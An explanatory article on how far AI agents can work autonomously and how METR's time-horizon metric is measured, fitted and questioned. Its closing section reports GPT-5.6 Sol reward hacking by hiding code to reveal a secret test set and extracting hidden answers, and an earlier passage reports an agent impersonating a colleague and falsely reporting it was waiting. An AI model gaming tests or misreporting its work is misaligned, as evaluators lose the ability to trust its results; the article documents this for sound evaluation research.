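# How far AI systems can carry open-ended research without human direction, and how the length of their autonomy is measured

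## What it means for an AI to carry research forward on its own

Autonomous AI research is investigation in which an AI system runs the experiments, reads the results and decides what to do next, with little or no human direction. Scientists have long used machines to compute, but they chose what to compute. AI companies now want AI systems to make some of those choices. In *Research acceleration* (2026), a September post about its internal work, OpenAI reported that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions. Much of the debate about autonomous research concerns how far apart these two goals are and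 how to measure progress from the first to the second.

### Agents and scaffolds

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT or Claude, produces text in response to text. In a chatbot, the model replies to a person's message and then does nothing until the person writes again. An *agent* is a language model that works in a loop. It writes a command, a tool such as a code runner or a web search executes it, and the model reads the result before writing the next command. The loop runs until the model reports that the job is finished, reaches a limit or asks a question.

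The *scaffold* is the software around the model that gives it tools and keeps the loop running. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) calls it the harness and adds that it assembles the text the model sees at each step, tracks the state of the work, and schedules checks and recovery. A test of an agent is therefore a test of the model and its scaffold together. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that tests AI systems, tries a new model on a small practice set of tasks and picks a suitable scaffold before the real test, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

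There is no agreed definition of an agent. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), from Claude's developer Anthropic, defines an agent as any AI system with tools that let it take actions, and autonomy as the degree to which the agent operates independently of human direction and oversight. On this account, autonomy depends on the model, how closely the user watches, and how the product works, so the same agent may run for an hour under one user and stop every minute under another.

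### An investigation, step by step

Suppose a company uses a small model to sort customer emails into forty categories. In May the model put 92% of a set of test emails into the right category. In June the company retrained it on newer emails and tested it on a new set, and it got 85% right. An engineer asks why the accuracy fell.

A chatbot given only the question can list the usual causes, such as bad labels, a change in what customers write about, or a software bug. An agent with access to the files can check for them. It compares the training data for the two months and finds that an export script shifted the labels by one row in a batch of 8,000 emails, so each email has its neighbor's label. The agent corrects the labels, retrains the model and finds that its accuracy is now 89%.

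The fault was real, and repairing it restored four of the seven lost points. Two training runs on identical data seldom score exactly the same, but chance might account for half a point, hardly for the remaining three, so something else probably lowered the score too. "What else lowered the score?" is a *follow-up question*, one that nobody could have set in advance because it arises only after an earlier result is in.

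The remaining three-point fall could mean that the script damaged other batches, that the June version of the training software is worse, or simply that the June test emails are harder. The agent could spend the night retraining with a dozen different settings, or it could take two minutes to run the old May model on the June test set. An experienced person would start with the two-minute check because it could make the retraining unnecessary. If the May model also scores 89% on the June emails, the test changed and there is no remaining fall to explain.

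Normally a person would step in more than once here. The engineer would want to approve the change to the training data. At 89%, someone would decide whether three points are worth more effort and which test to run, and someone would later read the final explanation and judge whether to believe it. Records from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, show breaks in similar places. When the agent stopped on its own, Anthropic found that it most often did so to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops). When people interrupted, it was most often to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). Claude itself classified the stops and interruptions, and the sessions were overwhelmingly software work, so the percentages are a rough guide to research in general.

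Carrying out a plan and choosing the next question are different abilities. If the engineer had written the plan beforehand (compare the data, repair any fault, retrain, report the score), the agent could have followed it without help, reported "89%" and stopped. A longer plan would have kept the agent busy for days without it making any important choices. A long unattended run is therefore poor evidence that an agent can direct research.

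OpenAI sorted the output of its internal coding agents using a scheme from the research group Epoch AI, which divides AI research into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate. Use grew in every category between January and August 2026, but high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of the agents' output. Counting text probably understates planning, because a decision to drop a line of work can take one sentence while the code for it takes thousands of lines. OpenAI's direct account of its own practice is stronger evidence. The company wrote that its people still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

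### Results a program can check and results people must judge

A *verifiable task* is one whose result is easy to check reliably. Examples include repairing a program until it passes a suite of automatic tests and proving a stated theorem in a formal language, where a proof checker accepts or rejects every line. A verifiable task can still be difficult to complete, since a proof that took years to find may take a computer seconds to confirm.

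An *open-ended task*, such as choosing a new research direction, has no fixed answer and no automatic check, so people who know the field have to judge the result. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes another example from METR's trials, in which models had to design new evaluations of AI systems and METR's researchers scored the designs.

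Most projects contain both steps that can be checked and steps that require judgment. In the email investigation, a short script can confirm that the labels in the bad batch are off by one row, and anyone can reproduce the accuracy measured after retraining. Whether the engineer should accept "bad labels plus a harder test" as the full explanation is a matter of judgment, although measurements inform it. Choosing between the overnight retraining and the two-minute check takes even more judgment, because no test suite can show which is right at the time, and the engineer may find out only after wasting a night.

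The distinction matters partly because of how companies train these models. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts a task many times and a scoring procedure rates each attempt. The training software then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the behavior in high-scoring attempts more likely. When a program can do the scoring, this process can run continuously without a human judge.

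Programming and mathematics suit the method well. Epoch AI found signs that AI progress had sped up on three measures that mostly concern those two fields, but cautioned that progress may not have sped up to the same extent on work that is harder to check. METR (2026) pointed out in a January note on the limits of its own method that any task a program can grade can also be used for training. This makes it hard to build an automatically graded test that does not overstate how well models do on real work.

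### Four measures of how long an agent works alone

Reports of agents "working for hours" may refer to any of several quantities. Suppose the agent in the email case chose badly at 89% and began the overnight retraining, and the engineer, who happened to be watching, broke in with one line: try the May model on the June test set. The agent did so and wrote a correct report. The same run then has these scores:

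| Measure | What it captures | The email investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Human time | How long a skilled person would need for the task | About 6 hours, by estimate |
| Run time | How long the agent worked by the clock | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| Steps or tokens | How many actions the agent took, or how much text it read and wrote | 130 tool calls, 2 million tokens |
| Unassisted success rate | The share of such tasks the agent finishes acceptably with no human intervention | This run counts as a miss, because the engineer stepped in |

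*Human time* describes the task, so it stays the same however fast or slow the agent is. But it depends on which person does the task. An engineer who built the email system might find the faulty batch in an hour, while a capable newcomer needs the full six, and METR says its own task lengths are closer to the newcomer's. Human time also depends on what counts as one task. METR does not treat a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could split them up. Its example of a long task, which resembles the email case, is debugging a complex system where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already failed.

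Some figures for how long a task takes a human come from timing people, and others are estimates. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reported that 25.6% of sampled individual users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had delegated at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours. A model estimated those times, and the sample covered 0.1% of the individual users who let OpenAI train on their queries. The figure measures how much work people ask for, not how long any agent ran or whether the work was good.

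*Run time* is how long an agent works before it finishes, asks something or is interrupted, and it is what most people picture when they hear that an agent worked alone for a long time. In Claude Code, the median turn lasted about 45 seconds in early 2026. Only the longest one in a thousand turns passed 45 minutes, a threshold that had been under 25 minutes a few months earlier. Anthropic cited these figures alongside METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5, a model of that period, could complete tasks that take humans nearly five hours about half the time, but warned that the two are not directly comparable. METR's estimate measures the difficulty of test tasks done with no human involved, while run time measures elapsed time in ordinary use, where users interrupt and the agent pauses for feedback. Run time can also fall as models improve, because a faster model finishes the same work sooner.

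The total time an organization's agents run doesn't measure how long any one of them can work alone. OpenAI calculated that by mid-August 2026 its research staff used 3.1 "agent-workdays", each eight hours of running time, for every human workday. Researchers can raise that ratio by running more agents at once, even if no single agent works alone for longer.

*Steps and tokens* (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) measure effort, which may be wasted. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague where some code was stored, copy the code and start a server. It renamed its own account to the colleague's name, sent the question to somebody else, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was still waiting. The run took 98 actions and 22 minutes, and the agent copied nothing. Repeated failure can turn a task that needs twenty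 operations into one that takes eighty, so a high count may be a sign of trouble. A high count also doesn't necessarily mean that the task required hard thinking. In one test, which simulates a vending business, runs pass 20 million tokens even though the decisions are simple.

The *unassisted success rate* comes closest to measuring whether someone can hand over a job and walk away, but it takes many runs to estimate. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that OpenAI put the October 2026 rate at 46% for research tasks that would take a human two to four hours and 35% for those that would take four to eight. Excluding assisted successes makes a large difference. In its September analysis, OpenAI found that over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed at least one human intervention, as the email investigation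 did.

METR's *time horizon*, the best-known figure in this field, is measured in human time. It is how long people take to do tasks that METR predicts an agent will complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR explains on its results page that the horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an agent can work alone, as readers often assume. It adds that agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A six-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a manager can safely delegate every task shorter than six hours. METR notes that some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, particularly where mistakes have serious consequences or are hard to spot.

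The tasks used to measure the horizon are also self-contained, and a program can score them. To turn the email investigation into such a task, the designers would have to plant both causes beforehand and write a program that checks the agent's answer for them. An agent could pass by finding those causes, but the result would not show whether it could choose a worthwhile question when nobody had planted anything to find.

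## Measuring task length by timing human experts

At the end of 2025, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes, the figure that opens AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast interview with the METR researcher David Rein. To produce the estimate, METR timed people on a large collection of tasks, ran the model on the same tasks, and fitted a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time people need. The time horizon is the point where this curve passes through 50%, not a success rate measured on a task of exactly that length.

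Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* because ordinary benchmarks made it hard to compare models of very different ability. A 2019 model would score near zero on a test hard enough to challenge a 2025 model, and the 2025 model would get full marks on anything the 2019 model could do. Measuring tasks by how long they take human experts puts both models on one scale.

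### Choosing the tasks

The original collection had 170 tasks from three suites. The largest, HCAST, supplied 97 varied software tasks that take people between one minute and 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven problems in machine-learning research engineering, each set at eight hours. The remaining 66, which METR calls Software Atomic Actions, are single steps that a developer completes in one to 30 seconds. METR wrote them to measure models from before 2023 as well.

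One of the shortest tasks, which takes about three seconds, is to pick out the shell script from four files: run.sh, run.txt, run.py and run.md. In a medium-length task, which takes about 56 minutes, the person or agent gets example files showing data before and after a format change, and has to infer the conversion rules and write a Python script that applies them. One of the eight-hour tasks is to speed up a working program that tests trades against past data by writing custom code to run its calculations on a graphics processor. The goal is to make the program thirty times faster without breaking any of its functions.

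Kwa and colleagues give a rough guide to what tasks of different lengths involve. A ten-minute task can be the easiest meaningful step in a real software project, such as configuring a common package. The shortest tasks that could stand alone as paid work take about an hour, and eight-hour tasks are valuable projects in themselves.

Some tasks are variants of one another, and a large family of variants could dominate the result. METR therefore divides each task's weight by the square root of the number of tasks in its family. Sixteen variants of one problem then count as much as four unrelated tasks.

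### Timing the people

METR hires contractors with an average of about five years' experience in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. For the original paper, METR collected more than 800 timed attempts totaling 2,529 hours.

The contractors succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench combined. METR uses only the successful attempts to rate an HCAST task, so a task's human time is how long it took the people who finished it. Because people also fail some of the time, a 50% horizon is not the task length at which agents and people do equally well.

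METR combines the successful times by taking their geometric mean, which means multiplying all n of them together and taking the nth root. Suppose four contractors finish a task in 1, 2, 2 and 16 hours. The ordinary average is 5 hours 15 minutes, longer than three of the four people needed. The geometric mean is the fourth root of 64, or about 2 hours 50 minutes, because one very slow person has less influence on it. It also suits the rest of the method, which uses the logarithm of time and so treats the step from one hour to two as equal to the step from eight hours to sixteen.

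METR uses a different rule for RE-Bench because people work on its tasks for a fixed time and their scores vary. METR assigns all seven tasks a length of eight hours and counts an agent as successful if it matches the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. METR had no human timings for 21 HCAST tasks, so its researchers estimated how long a person would need.

Kwa and colleagues also measured how much completion time depends on who does the task. On a small set of real changes to METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. The agents performed about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would predict. If the same ratios held elsewhere, a task that METR rates at eight hours would take someone who already knew the code between 27 and 96 minutes. That shorter time is the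 relevant one for a company deciding whether to give work to an agent or to its own experienced engineers.

### Running the agents

Kwa and colleagues ran each agent eight times on each task. METR has since reduced this to six, which comes to roughly a thousand runs per model. In each run, the agent works in a prepared computer environment with a limit on time and tokens. The whole set could in theory finish in a day, but it usually takes at least one to two weeks because software breaks, some tasks need repair, and reviewers have to check runs for *reward hacking*. An agent reward hacks when it gets a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task as intended.

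METR then reduces every run to a success or a failure. If a task has a graded score, METR sets the threshold for success at a level of human performance. For HCAST, this is the same target the contractors were trying to reach. If the target were a thirtyfold speedup, an agent that achieved a twentyfold speedup would be marked as a failure, the same as one that changed nothing.

An AI system with a 50% success rate across many tasks may succeed every time on some and fail every time on others. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon it first estimated at about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again would therefore help with some failed tasks but not others.

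This method depends on human time being a reasonable guide to how difficult a task is for agents, and on METR's tasks it is. The logarithm of human time accounted for about 80% of the variation in the models' success rates. The models also tended to pass and fail the same tasks, with an average correlation of about 0.73, which suggests that some tasks are harder for models in general and that human time captures much of this difference in difficulty.

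### Fitting the curve

For each agent METR fits a logistic curve, a standard S-shaped curve for predicting a probability. If p is the agent's chance of success and t is the task's human time, the curve is

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · log₂(t)

The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds of success. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time has four successes for each failure, so its odds are 4. On the right, α sets the agent's general level of success, and β sets how quickly its chances fall as tasks get longer. Because log₂(t) rises by one each time the human time doubles, each doubling multiplies the odds of success by e^(−β). The fitting procedure finds the α and β that best match the agent's record of successes and failures.

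At the 50% horizon success and failure are equally likely, so the odds are 1 and their logarithm is 0. Then α = β · log₂(t), which gives log₂(t) = α/β and a horizon of

t = 2^(α/β)

Kwa and colleagues write the formula with the horizon itself as one of the fitted numbers, but the curve is the same.

With t measured in hours, an agent with a 50% horizon of 8 hours and β = 0.6 has α = 0.6 × log₂(8) = 1.8. At the 80% horizon, the odds of success are 4, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386. Solving 1.386 = 1.8 − 0.6 · log₂(t) gives log₂(t) ≈ 0.69 and t ≈ 1.61 hours, or about 97 minutes. For a 32-hour task, log₂(32) = 5, so the log-odds are 1.8 − 3 = −1.2. The odds are e^(−1.2), about 0.30, and the chance of success is 0.30/1.30, or about 23%.

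| Human time of the task | Logarithm of the odds | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1.8 | 86% |
| 97 minutes | 1.39 | 80% |
| 4 hours | 0.6 | 65% |
| 8 hours | 0 | 50% |
| 16 hours | −0.6 | 35% |
| 32 hours | −1.2 | 23% |

Readers cannot tell from the eight-hour horizon alone that this agent fails about one in seven one-hour tasks and completes nearly a quarter of 32-hour tasks.

The slope in the example is realistic. The 50% horizon is longer than the 80% horizon by a factor of 2^(1.386/β), which depends only on β and is about 5 when β = 0.6. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β between about 0.54 and 0.69. The size of this gap has to do with how errors build up during long tasks. The example agent's 98% horizon on the same curve would be only about five minutes. METR does not report horizons at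 such high success rates because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

The formula also assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount, but Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty for agents hardly changes as human time rises from 2 to 30 minutes.

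### A doubling every seven months

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, which announced the method in March 2025, reported that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months over the previous six years. It also offered an explanation for why models at the time did extremely well on many benchmarks but were not reliably useful in people's daily work. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models then available, could do some tasks that take experts hours but was reliable only on tasks that take them up to a few minutes.

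Kwa and colleagues found that GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, while OpenAI's o3, released in spring 2025, had one of 110 minutes. They plotted the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line, whose slope gives a doubling time of 207 days. They repeated the calculation on 10,000 random redraws of the task families, tasks and runs to get a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

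They had more confidence in this slope than in any single model's horizon. If METR chose tasks unusually easy for agents, all the horizons would come out too long, but the ratios between models' horizons would change much less. A later reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), supports this view. It allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10%, although individual horizons changed more.

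Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed runs by a November 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, a later OpenAI model. GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of its failures, and o1 did so in only two. This improvement matters a great deal in research, where the first attempt at an experiment often doesn't work. Cases of giving up too early rose from 8 to 16, though o1's failures came from harder tasks. The agents also still struggled when they got no clear feedback or had to find information that nobody had pointed them to.

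The researchers also checked whether the trend held only for tidy tasks. They rated the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as limited resources or an environment that changes while the agent works. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length. However, their performance improved at a similar rate on the messier and less messy halves of the tasks, with no sign of leveling off on the messier half. This gives some reassurance that the trend isn't limited to tidy tasks, but even the messier tasks were scored automatically.

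Another check used SWE-bench Verified, a public benchmark of real problems from open-source software projects. The horizon doubled about every 70 days on this benchmark, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for models from 2024. Kwa and colleagues suspected that the benchmark's human times explained the difference. These times were estimates for an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the code, and they may be too low, especially for the easier problems. If easy problems take someone new to the code longer than estimated, the true range of task lengths is narrower than the estimated range, and the horizon grew more slowly than the 70-day figure implies.

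Extending the seven-month doubling trend, the paper predicted that AI systems would reach a horizon of one month of human work (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031. The researchers warned that the trend could change and noted that o3 was already above it.

### Time Horizon 1.1

By the end of 2025 the best models were passing most of the tasks. In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, a revised version of its measurements (METR, 2026). It added 73 HCAST tasks, dropped 15 old ones and revised another 53, bringing the total to 228. Most of the tasks it dropped or changed had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or an easy route to reward hacking. The number of tasks rated at eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of these and estimated the times for the rest.

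METR then measured 14 models again. The table gives the January figures for six of them.

| Model | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 | 95% interval, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | 1.6 to 7.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
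| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |

The older models' horizons went down and the newer models' went up, so the trend became steeper. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131, with an interval of 107 to 161. For models released since 2024, it fell from 109 days to 89. The doubling time for the whole period since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, but METR reused its old figures for the earliest models instead of rerunning them. The common claim that horizons double "every four months" comes from the post-2023 figure.

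Horizons that double every 207 days grow about 3.4 times in a year, while horizons that double every 131 days grow about sevenfold. Part of the difference comes from starting in 2023 instead of 2019, and part from the change of tasks. METR thought the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty from the old ones, because it had no strict rule for choosing them. Two equally careful testers could pick different tasks and get somewhat different growth rates from the same models.

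METR also moved its tests to Inspect, an open-source testing framework from the UK's AI Security Institute. On the original tasks, the move lowered o3's horizon from 94 to 78 minutes and raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 122 to 164 minutes. Both changes are well within the margins of error, and METR attributed most of the overall revision to the new tasks and to chance.

Other evidence also supported the faster pace. METR noted in January that horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months after the original paper appeared. That is about two and a half doublings, or one every three and a half months.

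### Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, two and a half months after Opus 4.5. METR soon revised its first estimate of the new model's horizon because of a mistake in *regularization*, a standard technique that discourages extreme values when fitting a curve. METR (2026) reported in a note on its modelling that correcting the mistake in March lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier ones. The January figures in the table above predate the correction.

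The corrected horizon for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who had recently joined METR, had predicted in January that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. In early March, two days after the correction, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her forecast was much too low.

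Moving from about 5 hours to 12 in two and a half months would mean a doubling every two months. But the bottom of the interval, 5.3 hours, is barely above the estimate for Opus 4.5, so these figures alone aren't enough to establish so fast a pace. Cotra didn't take the 12 hours literally and gave more weight to what the model could do on individual tasks. The collection had 19 software engineering tasks rated at more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably.

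The interval is wide because agents fail few of the long tasks. To locate the point where an agent succeeds half the time, METR needs some tasks that the agent usually passes and some that it usually fails. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, most of the original tasks had taken contractors eight hours or less, and even the enlarged collection is nearly saturated. With so few failures, small changes to β can move the 50% point by many hours.

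On May 8 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. The same day, METR posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Only five of the 228 tasks had a human time of 16 hours or more. Running each of them six times would give 30 results, but an agent often passes or fails a given task every time, so these results provide much less information than 30 independent tests. One task that was unusually easy or scored incorrectly could shift the success rate in that range by 20 percentage points.

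The figure for Mythos Preview is therefore best read as a lower limit. It shows that the model could handle most of what METR could test at the time, but gives little information about how much more the model could do.

### The longer tasks of November 2026

METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 20, 2026) reports tests of public models on skills that matter for AI research and development. The update adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the earlier collection. Newsroom America reports that the exponential trend continues on some capabilities. The models did worse on open-ended tasks, such as designing evaluations, than on coding.

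Citing the news site The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of tasks the best models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months.

A 40-hour work week is two and a half times the 16 hours at which METR's earlier measurements became unreliable. It is also near the top of the range that Cotra had thought likely for the end of the year. If 40 hours is a 50% horizon and the curve has the same slope as in the worked example, the 80% horizon would be about eight hours.

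A doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, means roughly tenfold growth in a year. It is shorter than the 131 days that METR calculated in January for models since 2023, and longer than its 89 days for models since 2024. The three figures cover different periods and tasks, so they don't show whether progress sped up or slowed down during 2026, but all three are much shorter than the original seven-month doubling time. A rough check against the old data gives a similar rate. Horizons grew 22-fold from o3's 110 minutes in April 2025 to about 40 hours in the autumn of 2026, which is nearly four and a half doublings, or about one every four months.

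If task length kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow from 40 hours to 167 hours, a working month, in about seven and a half months. AI systems would then reach month-long tasks in 2027, at least a year before the earliest date in the 2025 paper's forecast.

These projections depend on human completion times that few people have tested. Faisal reports that most of the times in the new collection are estimates, perhaps because measuring them would take so long. If half the contractors failed, as happened on the earlier tasks, METR might need six of them to get three successful timings of one 40-hour task. Six attempts could take 240 hours, almost a tenth of all the contractor time behind the original paper.

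Errors in the estimates would do limited harm if they were all by the same factor. If every estimate were twice the true time, every measured horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would not change. The problem is more serious if the factor grows with task length. Suppose estimates are accurate for 10-hour tasks, but 40-hour tasks are estimated at 80 hours. A model whose true horizon grew from 10 hours to 40 would have doubled it twice, but would appear to have doubled it three times. A measured doubling time of 3.6 months would then correspond to a true one of 5.4 months. Timing even a few people on the longest tasks would help to show whether the estimates become less accurate as tasks get longer.

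## How firm the time-horizon figures are

METR's 12-hour time-horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 may be off, and another careful team might get 7 hours from the same data. Even if the estimate is sound, readers may misinterpret it, for example by assuming that the model can do half the jobs that take an engineer a day and a half. More data and better curves would improve the estimate, but readers would still need to know what the tasks are like and whose hours METR counts to interpret it.

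### A flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's formula treats every doubling of the time a task takes a human as the same increase in difficulty. In October 2026, Drew Nguyen and William Fithian dropped that assumption and refitted METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models.

They replaced the straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a *spline*, a smooth curve made of joined pieces that can be steep in one place and flat in another. They required only that the curve never fall, so that longer tasks are never easier on average.

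They combined the spline with *item-response theory*, the statistics behind standardized exams. It works out how hard each question is and how able each student is at the same time, from the record of who got what right. A question that strong students miss must be hard, whatever the examiner expected. Here the agents are the students and the tasks are the questions. The chance that agent j completes task i is

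p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(α_j − β·θ_i)))

where α_j is the agent's ability, θ_i is the task's difficulty, and β is the same for every agent. Human time helps to predict θ but doesn't fix it, so two tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty.

Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes of human time and rises in close to a straight line elsewhere. A tenfold rise in the horizon therefore reflects a larger increase in difficulty at some points than at others. In an invented example with β = 1, typical difficulty is 2.0 for three-minute tasks, 2.2 for 30-minute tasks and 4.2 for five-hour tasks, so the first tenfold rise adds 0.2 to difficulty and the second adds 2.0.

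| Agent's ability | 50% horizon | Success on 3-minute tasks | Success on 30-minute tasks | Success on 5-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 3 minutes | 50% | 45% | 10% |
| 2.2 | 30 minutes | 55% | 50% | 12% |
| 4.2 | 5 hours | 90% | 88% | 50% |

The second agent has ten times the time horizon of the first but is barely better at anything. The next tenfold rise has the same height on METR's chart, but it takes ten times as much extra ability and raises the agent's success rate on five-hour tasks from just over 10% to 50%.

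The change matters most for six models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, some of whose new estimates fall outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the old and new curves are nearly the same. To check that they weren't just fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. Their curves were more accurate than a straight-line version on all 12 measures, but for most individual models the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

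An agent's repeated runs on a task all ended the same way in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent.

One of their results is reassuring for METR. When they plotted the agents' abilities without converting them into minutes, and rescaled the axis, the points matched METR's chart almost exactly (R² = 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match). METR's chart may be a more accurate record of ability on these tasks than of time. But no task in the collection takes longer than about 30 hours, and difficulty may not keep rising in a straight line after that. Going from 40 hours to 400 could take as little extra ability as going from 3 minutes to 30, or far more than any earlier tenfold increase.

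### Curves, tasks and human times

METR tested its assumptions in the March 2026 note on modelling. It focused on Opus 4.6, whose estimate depended most on those assumptions because the model was closest to the limit of the tasks.

In one test, METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this only improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Opus 4.6 occasionally fails a trivial task, and the standard curve gives such failures almost no probability unless its slope is shallow. A shallow curve also stays above 50% up to longer task lengths, even though failing a one-minute task is hardly evidence of skill at 12-hour ones. With those failures changed to passes, the curve became steeper and the 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours.

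METR went on to try other curves, other selections of tasks and corrections for errors in the human times.

| Change to the analysis | Opus 4.6's 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| None | 12 hours |
| Redraw the tasks at random | 5.3 to 66 hours (95% interval) |
| Use another reasonable curve | As low as about 8 hours |
| Leave out the public tasks | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Correct for errors in human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
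| Leave out the public tasks and correct for errors | 5 hours 20 minutes |

Most of the changes lower the estimate, but every resulting estimate stays inside the interval that METR had already published. METR concluded that the selection of tasks creates more uncertainty than the analysis does.

A few tasks can greatly change a model's measured horizon. Leaving out the public tasks, which make up about 15% of the collection, changes the 50% horizon by no more than 5 to 10% for most models. It cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, almost entirely because of a handful of RE-Bench problems. Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on one of these, which Opus 4.5 had always failed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign in its own simple checks that the model had memorized the RE-Bench ones. METR suspects that Opus 4.6 is just very good at problems of this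 kind, where the goal is to make a program faster or raise a score.

The human times are rough too. METR calculated that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of its researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. Tasks whose lengths were overestimated are more likely to end up among those with the longest recorded times, so on average the longest tasks are shorter than recorded.

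To correct for this, METR added more random error to the human times, measured how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to zero error. This gave the figure of 7 hours 38 minutes. The method is shaky, and METR could not rule out a reduction of anywhere from 0 to 60%. In a cruder but somewhat reassuring check, METR counted every task longer than eight hours as exactly eight, and recent models' horizons fell by only 10 to 15%. This suggests that the horizons are not long because of large overestimates of the longest tasks.

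ErnestScribbler's reanalysis of November 29, 2026 found an error in the opposite direction. METR ignores contractors' failed attempts because, as it explained in its January note on limitations, contractors often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. But a contractor who gives up after six hours still provides some evidence that the task takes longer than that. When ErnestScribbler took failed attempts into account, horizons rose by 28 to 47%.

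A larger uncertainty is whether METR's contractors were, as a group, faster or slower than the people a reader has in mind. ErnestScribbler calculated that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3 but hardly change the doubling times. Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon could then be about 5 hours or about 28.

If METR gave its harder tasks to its better contractors, the long tasks would look shorter than they are for an ordinary contractor. The newest models' horizons would then be too low compared with the older models', and true progress would be faster, with a shorter doubling time, than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler had no data to test for this bias.

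### GPT-5.6 Sol and the runs in which it cheated

All these analyses assume that METR knows which runs succeeded. That became hard to decide in June 2026, when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more reward hacking, which METR calls cheating, than in any other public model it had run on the same scaffold. On one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the contents of a secret test set. On another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

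METR's normal rule is to count such runs as failures. It also calculated the horizon in two other ways.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

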